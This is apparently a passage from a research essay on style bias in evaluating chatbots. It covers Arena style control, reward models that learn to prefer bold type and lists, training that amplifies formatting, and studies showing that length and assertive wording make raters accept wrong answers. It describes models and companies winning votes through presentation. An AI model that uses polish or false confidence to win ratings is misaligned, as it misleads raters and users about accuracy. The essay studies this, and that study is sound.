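Unlike NVIDIA's raters, these visitors ask their own questions and are not told to put correctness first. Their votes are therefore better evidence of what people choose on their own than of what trained raters choose.

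The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula that companies use to train reward models, but it scores each model rather than each answer. A model's score, called its strength, rises when people prefer its answers, whether because they are more accurate or because they look better.

### Putting style into the formula

In 2024 the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to separate these two reasons. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a method called style control, which adds four measures of style to the formula:

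P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

D = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁ × Length + γ₂ × Lists + γ₃ × Headings + γ₄ × Bold

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each of the four style terms is positive if A's answer has more of that feature than B's, and each γ is a weight that shows how strongly the feature predicts votes. The computer estimates the strengths and weights together, by finding the values that best fit all the votes.

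LMSYS calculated each style term as a proportion:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the result is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. LMSYS then normalised the results to make the weights comparable. It estimated them with all four features in the formula, with formatting alone and with length alone:

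| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two equally strong models answer the battery question. A's answer is the same length as B's but has one unit more of each formatting feature: lists, headings and bold type. (If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, one unit is a standard deviation.) With all four features in the formula, D is 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.074, so A wins 51.8 percent of the time. If A's answer is also one unit longer, D rises to 0.323 and A wins 58.0 percent of the time. With the extra length but no extra formatting, A would win 56.2 percent of the time.

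When the formula leaves out length, the three formatting weights add up to 0.211, which would give A 55.3 percent of the votes. Adding length removes about two thirds of that apparent effect, presumably because formatted answers also tend to be longer.

A longer answer usually makes more claims, so length is mostly not a matter of polish. The 51.8 percent is the part of the result closest to polish, and it is a small advantage.

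### Which models moved

Small advantages can change a ranking when models are close together. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes its leaderboard software, the ten highest-rated models are within 63 points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, one extra unit of length is worth about 43 points, and one extra unit each of lists, headings and bold type is worth about 13 points in total.

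These are some of the overall ranks from 2024, with ties allowed:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small, cheap models, had ranked level with the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it when LMSYS controlled for length and formatting. Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when LMSYS controlled for length but eight when it controlled for formatting, so it seems to have lost votes because of its plain style. Ranks also changed for hard questions, where one might expect voters to care most about substance. With both controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th on hard questions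 and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, slightly bigger moves than in the overall ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th, a smaller drop than in the overall ranking.

### How the leaderboard treats style now

All of these models are long out of date, but style control has become routine. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the style-control formula. The weights for length (0.238) and headings (0.029) hardly changed. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

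The Llama model shows why the site cares. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena did not suggest that formatting was the main thing Meta had customised, but a company that trains a model to win votes has every reason to use formatting if it helps.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published with 140,000 conversations in July 2025, found that the style weights had been fairly stable over time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula, without style control, by default because style affected votes on search answers differently. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. By 2026, Arena was publishing its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with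 and without style control.

In May 2026 Arena applied the same method to two other biases, adding one term for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and another for the advantage a model gets when an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same company. Its newer leaderboard for AI agents relies less on votes and also counts user behaviour, such as whether people download the files an agent produces.

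### What the regression can't show

LMSYS described its analysis as observational, meaning that nobody randomly assigned formatting to answers. The models probably used lists more often when an answer had several useful points. Voters could then be choosing those answers for their content, while the formula would attribute the preference to the list. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can also make it better.

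The weights could also understate how much people like headings, if models add headings when they have little to say and voters mark those answers down for lacking substance. The weights are also averages over every kind of question, so they could be small because formatting hardly matters, or because it helps in a comparison of five laptops but annoys people who want a one-line answer.

Style control can also take away deserved credit, because the formula attributes any votes that a list predicts to style, even if the list made the answer more useful. So the controlled ranking can't be treated as the true one. And since a vote doesn't distinguish liking an answer from believing it, the weights don't show whether formatting affects liking or belief.

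A second set of votes shows how easily such a regression can mislead. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users a second answer beside the one from the model they are using. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67 percent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Users also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load.

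Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something else about slow answers could explain the votes. The same caution applies to the formatting result, which comes from the same regression. Still, these users were not easily impressed novices, as 88.6 percent had a college degree.

Scale AI also controlled for each feature separately. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting left Pro in 1st and moved Flash up to 3rd. OpenAI's o3, which often returned unformatted text, gained the most from the formatting control, rising from 9th to 5th, but it was 9th again with all the controls together. As on Chatbot Arena, length seems to matter more than formatting for most models.

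### Lists, bold type, links and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the answers that people chose on Chatbot Arena with the ones they rejected. They did the same for a collection in which GPT-4 was the judge. These are the percentages of answers that contained each feature:

| Feature | People: chosen | People: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
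|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.61 | 4.54 | 42.76 | 16.78 |
| List | 38.84 | 31.67 | 61.73 | 49.96 |
| Link | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Emoji | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 1.40 |

We can use the first row to calculate the minimum share of pairs in which people chose the answer with bold type when only one answer had it. Pairs with bold type in both answers add equally to the chosen and rejected columns, so removing them makes the remaining difference proportionally larger. People therefore chose the answer with bold type at least 7.61 / (7.61 + 4.54) = 63 percent of the time. The same calculation gives at least 55 percent for lists.

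These figures are higher than the regression would suggest, but they don't control for length or for which model wrote the answer. The chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and stronger models may also have used more bold type. The true effect of bold type on people could therefore be much smaller.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours answers with emojis or links, while people don't. The human raters in their data also slightly favoured both, but too few answers contained either to settle the question.

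Their second test was better controlled. For each feature they took 200 answers that contained it, made copies without it, and had AI judges compare the two. A judge that ignored formatting would prefer the original about half the time. This table counts a tie as half a win:

| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
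| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 26.5% |

Most of the judges strongly preferred bold type, but they agreed on little else. FsfairX and OffsetBias usually marked answers down for emojis, which GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic rewarded. A taste for formatting is therefore not something every AI judge has to have. It probably depends on the training data. (A link is also a doubtful example of polish, since it can point the reader to a source.)

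Only models judged these matched pairs, so the table, including GPT-4's 89.5 percent, is not evidence of human preferences.

### People and models on the same pairs

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, provides a small direct comparison. He wrote the same content once in Markdown, the simple code that chat programs display as headings, lists and bold type, and once in plain prose. Five AI judges then compared the two versions. He measured their bias as

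Bias = share choosing Markdown − share choosing plain prose

so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means that the judge always chose Markdown. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Two people also judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time on the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human average at 53 percent.

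The human sample is too small to support Soumik's conclusion from the gap that the models are biased and that Markdown isn't really more readable. Two people gave 60 judgments, and even if we treat those as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for their preference for Markdown runs from about 44 to 69 percent. That range includes no preference, and also a preference as strong as the 63 percent for bold type on Chatbot Arena. The result does make it unlikely that these two people shared the strongest models' near-automatic preference for Markdown.

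People and models may also judge formatting differently, because a person usually sees Markdown as a laid-out page, while a language model receives the asterisks and number signs as text. Research on the legibility of print therefore can't explain a model's preference for formatting. More likely, the model has learned that these symbols tend to accompany answers that people or other models approved.

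### How a slight preference becomes a formatted model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training weakens raters' preference for formatting. They removed every pair containing bold type or lists from the data used to train reward models, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature, always marking the formatted answer as better.

The reward model scored answers with lists higher 51 percent of the time without the added pairs, and 77.5 percent of the time when those pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data. For bold type, the figure rose from 57.5 to 88 percent. The original collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 percent is at most about 500 pairs.

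A few examples probably had a large effect because they were clear. The two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, so only formatting could explain the label, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted this pattern. Real raters are less consistent, and the formatted answers they compare usually differ in content as well. The experiment shows that a reward model can pick up a bias from very little data, but it doesn't show that 500 ordinary votes would be enough.

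Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model on the reward model's scores. In one of their methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model wrote five answers to each question, and training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely.

An extreme example shows why this can multiply formatting. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers contain bold type, and the reward model always scores those above the rest. The winner out of five answers contains bold type if at least one of them does, which happens 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The losing answer contains it only if all five do, which happens about once in 3,000 questions. In almost every training pair where bold type appears, therefore, only the winner has it. If the model then uses bold type in 40 percent of its answers, the winner in the next round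 will contain it 92 percent of the time.

In the experiments, DPO made a Llama model use more bold type and more lists, even with the reward model that had seen no formatted examples. Running DPO in rounds, with the model writing new answers each time, increased formatting more than training on a single batch. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that also keeps scoring new answers, increased it more than single-batch DPO too. After one round with 20,000 questions, the model was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 in a single batch, and later rounds made it more biased.

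Zhang and colleagues argue that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content, so even a slight but consistent preference among raters may be enough to affect how models format their answers. The experiments used small models, though, and a company that notices too many bullet points can correct for them.

### Correcting the reward

To correct for formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues deleted every training pair that contained the unwanted formatting, which removed 57 percent of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no formatting bias but was worse at identifying good answers.

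Their alternative gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer the judge preferred. A second objective pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with the amount of formatting and the format score to be strongly correlated with it:

Penalty = |correlation of quality score with formatting| − correlation of format score with formatting

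The penalty is smallest when the format score captures everything that formatting predicts. Discarding the format score should then leave a reward that does not depend on formatting.

One practical problem was that fewer than 2 percent of answers in some datasets contain bold type, so many batches of training data had nothing to correlate. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs that did contain it and skipping the penalty for the others. These are the results on four parts of RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can pick the better answer, after removing pairs in which only one answer was formatted:

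| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two scores, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

The corrected model lost almost all of its preference for formatting. It still recognised good answers almost as well as before, and did so better on reasoning questions. When it ranked eight existing chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, similar to the effect of style control on its Chatbot Arena ranking.

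But neutrality isn't always the right goal. If a list makes instructions easier to follow, a neutral reward model's score leaves out a real benefit. The method also requires someone to name each feature and write a rule for counting it, which is easy for bold type but much harder for smooth or impressive wording.

### Correcting for wording

Training a model to remove some biases can also change biases the training doesn't target, in either direction. OffsetBias's developers made it by training FsfairX further on data meant to remove several biases other than a preference for formatting. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

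*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how wording affects AI judges that score research ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, has 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Some versions change only the style, for example by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others change the substance by removing the idea's support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail. People who checked a sample of the style changes found that about 93 percent kept the scientific content. None of the versions tests headings or lists.

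The researchers used three measures:

- The style bias index is the average size of the difference between an idea's score in a given style and its score in a neutral paraphrase. It ignores direction, so a judge that dislikes grand language also gets a high figure.
- The substance recognition rate is how often a judge scores the better version of an idea above the worse one.
- The adversarial win rate is how often a good idea in plain language scores above a weak idea in impressive language.

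Four general-purpose models averaged 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554. The last figure is the adversarial win rate, and it means that impressive wording fooled these AI judges almost half the time on average, but the models differed greatly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, almost always failed this test. Without it, the average would be 0.70.

Telling the judges to watch out for style barely helped, raising the adversarial win rate from 0.554 to 0.571. Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify the style of each idea and show the judge how far the wording departed from neutral language. This raised the win rate to 0.899 and the substance recognition rate to 0.759, while the style bias index fell only slightly, to 0.501. The judges still changed their scores when the wording changed, but they became much better at identifying the stronger idea.

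That combination is more useful than indifference to style. One specialised reviewing model had a style bias index of just 0.078 in one setting, but it never scored the better version of an idea above the worse one, so it had apparently stopped distinguishing between ideas.

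## Whether polish makes raters more confident in wrong answers

Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that raters slightly prefer formatted answers, but this does little harm if they still notice mistakes. The fourth premise of the argument about raters is that polish makes them surer of wrong answers as well as right ones. A limited search found no experiment that tests this by changing only the layout of AI answers. The closest experiments changed length or wording instead. They suggest that longer explanations and assertive wording can make people trust wrong answers more, but headings and bullet points might not have the same effect.

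### An experiment that would settle it

The test described earlier, with a right and a wrong battery answer each shown plain and polished, could grow into a full experiment:

1. The experimenter picks questions that have known answers but that most raters can't answer from memory, like the one about the phone battery. For each question, they write a right answer and a plausible wrong one of about the same length.
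2. They make a plain and a formatted version of each answer, with the same claims in the same order. Headings name the topic without repeating a claim, because repetition by itself makes claims seem truer.
3. Each rater sees every question once, in one of the four versions picked at random, and half of the answers they see are wrong.
4. The rater accepts or rejects each answer and gives the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that it is correct.
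5. Raters may search the web, and the computer records how often they do so and how long they spend.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) already contains part of this design. Each participant judged four right and four wrong AI answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, which gave them a reason to be careful. Different groups saw different supporting material, such as the model's reasoning or an explanation of why its answer was correct. Showing each group a different layout instead would give most of the experiment described here.

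Time is the hardest of these measures to interpret. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people took had almost no relationship with their accuracy (r = .099). A slow rater may be checking a claim or just struggling through a dense paragraph, and formatting could reduce reading time without affecting the checking. Counting searches would help separate the two.

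### More acceptance without better judgment

Suppose the experiment gives these invented results:

| | Plain | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 42% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.16 | −0.49 |

Raters accept more right answers and more wrong answers when the answers are formatted. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates two possible reasons for this, a change in sensitivity (how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones) and a change in response bias (how readily they accept an answer of either kind).

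The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how correct it is, and that the rater accepts any answer whose impression passes some threshold. Impressions vary along a bell curve, and right answers make a better impression on average. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

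The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.842 and 30 percent becomes −0.524. For plain answers, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37. For formatted answers, it is almost the same, at 1.175 − (−0.202) = 1.38.

Response bias uses the same two numbers:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

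A c of 0 means that the rater leans neither way, and a negative c means that they lean towards accepting answers. Formatting moves c from −0.16 to −0.49, a shift of about a third of a standard deviation towards accepting, but these raters can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

Formatting increases acceptance of right and wrong answers by almost the same amount on the z scale. In percentage points, acceptance rises more for wrong answers (12 points) than for right ones (8 points), because right answers start closer to 100 percent and have less room to rise. If formatting had instead helped raters catch mistakes, so that they accepted 88 percent of right answers and only 22 percent of wrong ones, d′ would have risen to 1.95.

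The practical effect of formatting depends on how many answers are wrong. If half are wrong, the share of correct verdicts falls slightly, from 75 to 73 percent. If only a tenth are, it rises from 79 to 85 percent, because accepting an answer is usually the right decision, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also rises, from 4 to 5 percent. So if a company's models are mostly right, formatting could improve its raters' overall accuracy while letting more mistakes through.

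The experiment would need to be fairly large. If 200 raters judged eight answers each, and all 1,600 judgments were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in c would be about ±0.14, narrow enough to detect the shift in the example. The interval for the change in d′ would be about ±0.28, so the experiment could miss a modest gain or loss in sensitivity.

### What the two theories predict

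Fluency research and self-validation theory lead to different predictions for this experiment. Both are inferences from work on other materials, such as trivia statements and campus proposals.

If people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, and formatting makes reading easier, then formatting should make every answer seem a little more likely to be correct. If polish instead makes raters surer of their own thoughts, it should strengthen whatever they already think. For example, if a rater notices that the polished battery answer can't explain why a phone often works again once it warms up, polish would make the rater surer that the answer is wrong.

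A simple model shows where the predictions differ. It uses the log odds L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's probability that the answer is correct. L is 0 when p is 50 percent.

Ease as a truth cue: new L = L + a

Self-validation: new L = k × L

With a = 0.5 and k = 1.5, two values picked for illustration, these are the probabilities that two raters would give to the wrong battery answer:

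| Rater | Plain | Formatted, if ease is a truth cue | Formatted, if polish validates thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't noticed the error | 70% | 79% | 78% |
| Has noticed the error | 20% | 29% | 11% |

The theories make almost identical predictions for raters who believe a wrong answer, but opposite predictions for raters who doubt it. An experiment therefore can't distinguish the theories if its errors are too subtle for anyone to notice. Some raters must have doubts, and the experimenters must be able to identify them, for instance by asking raters to list their thoughts.

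The theories also make different predictions about verdicts. Adding a constant to everyone's log odds moves some raters from just under 50 percent to just over it, so they accept answers they would have rejected, which would produce the invented results above. Multiplying log odds moves nobody across 50 percent, so in this simple form, self-validation makes raters surer of their verdicts without changing them. An experiment that recorded only acceptance would not detect this effect.

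Both theories may be wrong about formatting. A clear layout could help more raters notice the error, which would lower acceptance of wrong answers. Or it could remind them of a machine and make them distrust everything.

### Longer explanations

The best evidence that a surface feature can raise confidence without improving judgment comes from a study of explanation length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to each estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct for 40 questions. The answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement of how confident the model was.

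Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing gives .50. The average was .54 with long explanations and .57 with none, and there was moderate evidence of no difference between them.

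This is close to the fourth premise, with length in place of polish. But long explanations usually contain more reasons than short ones, so people may have responded to the reasons. They were also so bad at the task that their judgment had little room to get worse, whereas the raters in the invented example would have an AUC of about .83. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the harder questions, and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. Raters who know the subject or search the web might be less swayed by a long explanation.

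Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, which first appeared in 2023, varied both the length of answers and the errors in them. They used GPT-4 to write answers to 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were factually correct but contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. A group of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom the study called experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

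These are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

| Answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Extra length raised crowd workers' Elo ratings by 121 points for correct answers and 88 points for answers with several major errors, so wrong answers got most of the same benefit. Crowd workers rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one and, by the Elo formula, would prefer it about 58 percent of the time. Experts would choose the short correct answer about 69 percent of the time, though their ratings are less precise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

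When Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy separately, the long correct answers still scored higher than the short correct ones, by 1056 to 963 among crowd workers and 1180 to 1040 among experts, although neither version had planted errors. So the preference for long answers doesn't seem to be only about usefulness, and people apparently take detail as a sign of accuracy. This is reasonable in ordinary life, where someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, but an AI model can produce detail whether or not its answer is right.

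### Smooth and assertive wording

Wording is a closer measure of polish than length. In the table above, bad grammar lowered the crowd's rating of a long correct answer by 76 points, slightly more than several major factual errors did (66 points). Bad grammar lowered the experts' rating by 54 points, while the errors lowered it by 270. When crowd workers judged accuracy alone, they still rated the ungrammatical answer 41 points below the well-written one, so they would call the well-written one more accurate about 56 percent of the time.

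So clumsy wording may make a correct answer look slightly less accurate. This doesn't show that smooth wording makes a wrong answer look more accurate, because none of the answers had both bad grammar and factual errors. Most AI answers are grammatical anyway, and the difference between good and bad grammar is much more noticeable than the difference between decent and elegant prose.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of AI answers with hidden instructions. They told models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or to use very simple or very complex language. Crowd workers then marked each answer for factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. These are the percentages of answers marked as containing a factual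 error:

| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowd workers marked errors in fewer answers than the researchers did in every style, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. They marked about a tenth as many assertive answers as the researchers did, compared with more than half as many cautious ones. These ratios only roughly indicate how many errors the crowd caught, because the two groups may not have marked the same answers. The difference between styles is still the nearest thing to direct evidence that wording can hide mistakes from raters.

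But the instructions changed more than wording. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They also excluded refusals, which made up 24 percent of the cautious answers. If they divided their subset of 300 evenly, they checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages could easily be off by ten points. They acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

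The rows for simple and complex language count against the idea that ease of reading hides errors. If it did, crowd workers should have caught a much smaller share of the errors in simple answers than in complex ones. They marked about a fifth as many simple answers as the researchers did and about a quarter as many complex ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. An assertive tone seems to work differently, perhaps by suggesting that the writer knows the answer. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that people gave much lower probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to those that began with "I am sure". Relying on this wording is sensible if it reflects what the model knows, but it misleads people if the model always sounds sure.

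### Layout and rewriting

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), the study closest to a test of layout, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but simpler step-by-step traces were better for checking the reasoning. With the formats they preferred, participants more often saw errors in correct reasoning. They also reported high trust but were unwilling to verify what they read.

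These results only partly fit the argument about raters. That argument would lead us to expect people to trust without checking, but false alarms make people reject correct work, which is the opposite of the easy acceptance in the invented example. The formats also organise the reasoning differently, so the comparison isn't between plain and decorated versions of the same text.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a related result for reasoning with planted errors. Higher trust was associated with lower error detection (r = −.45). Finding an error gives someone good reason to trust the reasoning less, so this correlation would appear even if trust had no effect on checking.

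Two studies of rewritten text changed several features of the text at once. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), two AI models rewrote six real posts in different ways. On average, the rewritten posts had 92 percent more paragraphs, 64 percent more line breaks and 42 percent more words. In a preregistered experiment, 214 people rated original and rewritten posts without knowing that AI was involved.

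Rewriting changed trustworthiness by only 0.016 points on a 5-point scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125). This is good evidence against a large average effect of this kind of polish when people see one post at a time. Raters often see two answers together, and Joos and colleagues accept that their design probably understates the effect a direct comparison would show. The posts also couldn't be right or wrong in the way an answer about batteries can, so the study provides little evidence about confidence in errors. It is still worrying that posts were trusted 0.23 points more when the prompt asked the model to fit the post to LinkedIn and invent an extra idea than when it just asked for a refined version, although readers had no way to check where the idea came from.

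In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which relayed the important parts to the next. In each of several surveys, about 200 people read either the original or the final version. Credibility ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7 for a heavily hedged text about artificial sweeteners, and from 3.42 to 4.31 for one written with absurd certainty. Scores on questions about the facts in a news article fell from 81 percent among readers of the original to 42 percent among readers of the final version.

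These results come from different texts, so together they don't show that a text grows more convincing as it grows less informative. The article also shrank from 195 words to about 50, and readers can't recall facts that the agents deleted. They seem to have noticed the loss, since they rated the information in the short version as less sufficient. In a survey about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, readers of the relayed version were less confident in their own position (4.61 out of 7, against 5.31), even though the agents' prose may have been smoother.

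Zhang and colleagues' study of fabricated summaries doesn't isolate fluency either, because it had no clumsy versions for comparison. Its unlabelled falsehoods were about silk and matcha, while its unlabelled truths were about quantum computing, so a difference in how plausible these topics sound could have hidden or created a difference in how people responded to truths and falsehoods.

These are the features that each study varied, and whether the material included known errors:

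| Study | What varied | Known errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated certainty | Yes |
| Wu and Aji | Length, spelling and grammar | Yes |
| Hosking and colleagues | Tone and complexity of wording, with some change in length and content | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | Organisation of the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Joos and colleagues | Layout, wording and length together | No |
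| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Wording, length and content together | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Labels beside the text, with its layout held constant | Yes |

### When text sounds like a machine wrote it

Polish could also backfire. Many people now associate tidy lists and uniform, agreeable prose with chatbots, and some think less of a text that has them. In the LinkedIn experiment, participants who said they judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the rewritten posts lower than the originals (r = −.18). The correlation is weak, and people who dislike AI may differ from others in many ways.

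Such readers can't apply the penalty accurately, because they are poor at recognising AI text. Participants correctly identified the source of a post in 49 percent of judgments, or 57 percent if "don't know" answers are left out. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty among 69 people with machine learning experience who rated abstracts of research papers. Their beliefs about who had written an abstract were unreliable but still affected their ratings. They rated human abstracts edited by an AI model highest and abstracts the model had written from scratch lowest, so polish can still help when a person supplied the substance.

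Experiments with labels show that disclosing AI involvement can by itself lower trust in a text's writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of several texts, then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of each text. Trust in the writers generally fell, especially for personal writing such as letters. The texts didn't change between ratings, so style can't explain the drop.

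But an AI label doesn't always lower trust. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to judge comments, some of which contained a fallacy. An AI label didn't significantly change trust compared with no label (2.88 against 2.71), while a human label raised it to 3.69. None of the labels significantly changed how confident people were. Most studies in this area measured trust, and this result is a reason not to treat them as if they had measured confidence.

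This probably doesn't protect raters much. They know that an AI model wrote both answers they are comparing, so a general distrust of AI should lower their opinion of both and leave the comparison unchanged. Only a dislike of the style itself would count against the more polished answer.

### Separate scores and visible evidence

A single verdict can mix up accuracy and presentation, so Wu and Aji tried separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This worked when GPT-4 was the judge. With a single score, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096). When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher (1158 to 993).

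Asking about accuracy separately did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. When asked only about accuracy, they gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955, so they could hardly tell them apart. A separate question doesn't help someone who hasn't checked the facts, and most of these workers probably hadn't, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each verdict.

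Raters' overall impression of an answer may also affect how they rate its separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different request. The workers called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. Similarly, a tidy layout could give raters a good overall impression that leads them to rate an answer as more accurate.

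Showing raters evidence looks more promising, as long as the evidence is good. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant one of three summaries beside a panel that counted its verified claims. With the panel, people rated true summaries 8.08 out of 10 on average and false ones 3.93. With a simple AI label, the gap was much smaller, 6.70 to 5.04. But the panel was always right because the researchers set it by hand. In their test on 200 AI answers, the automatic score that would have to replace the hand-set values identified fabrications barely better than chance (AUC .535), so a panel based on it would look polished but give raters little reliable evidence.

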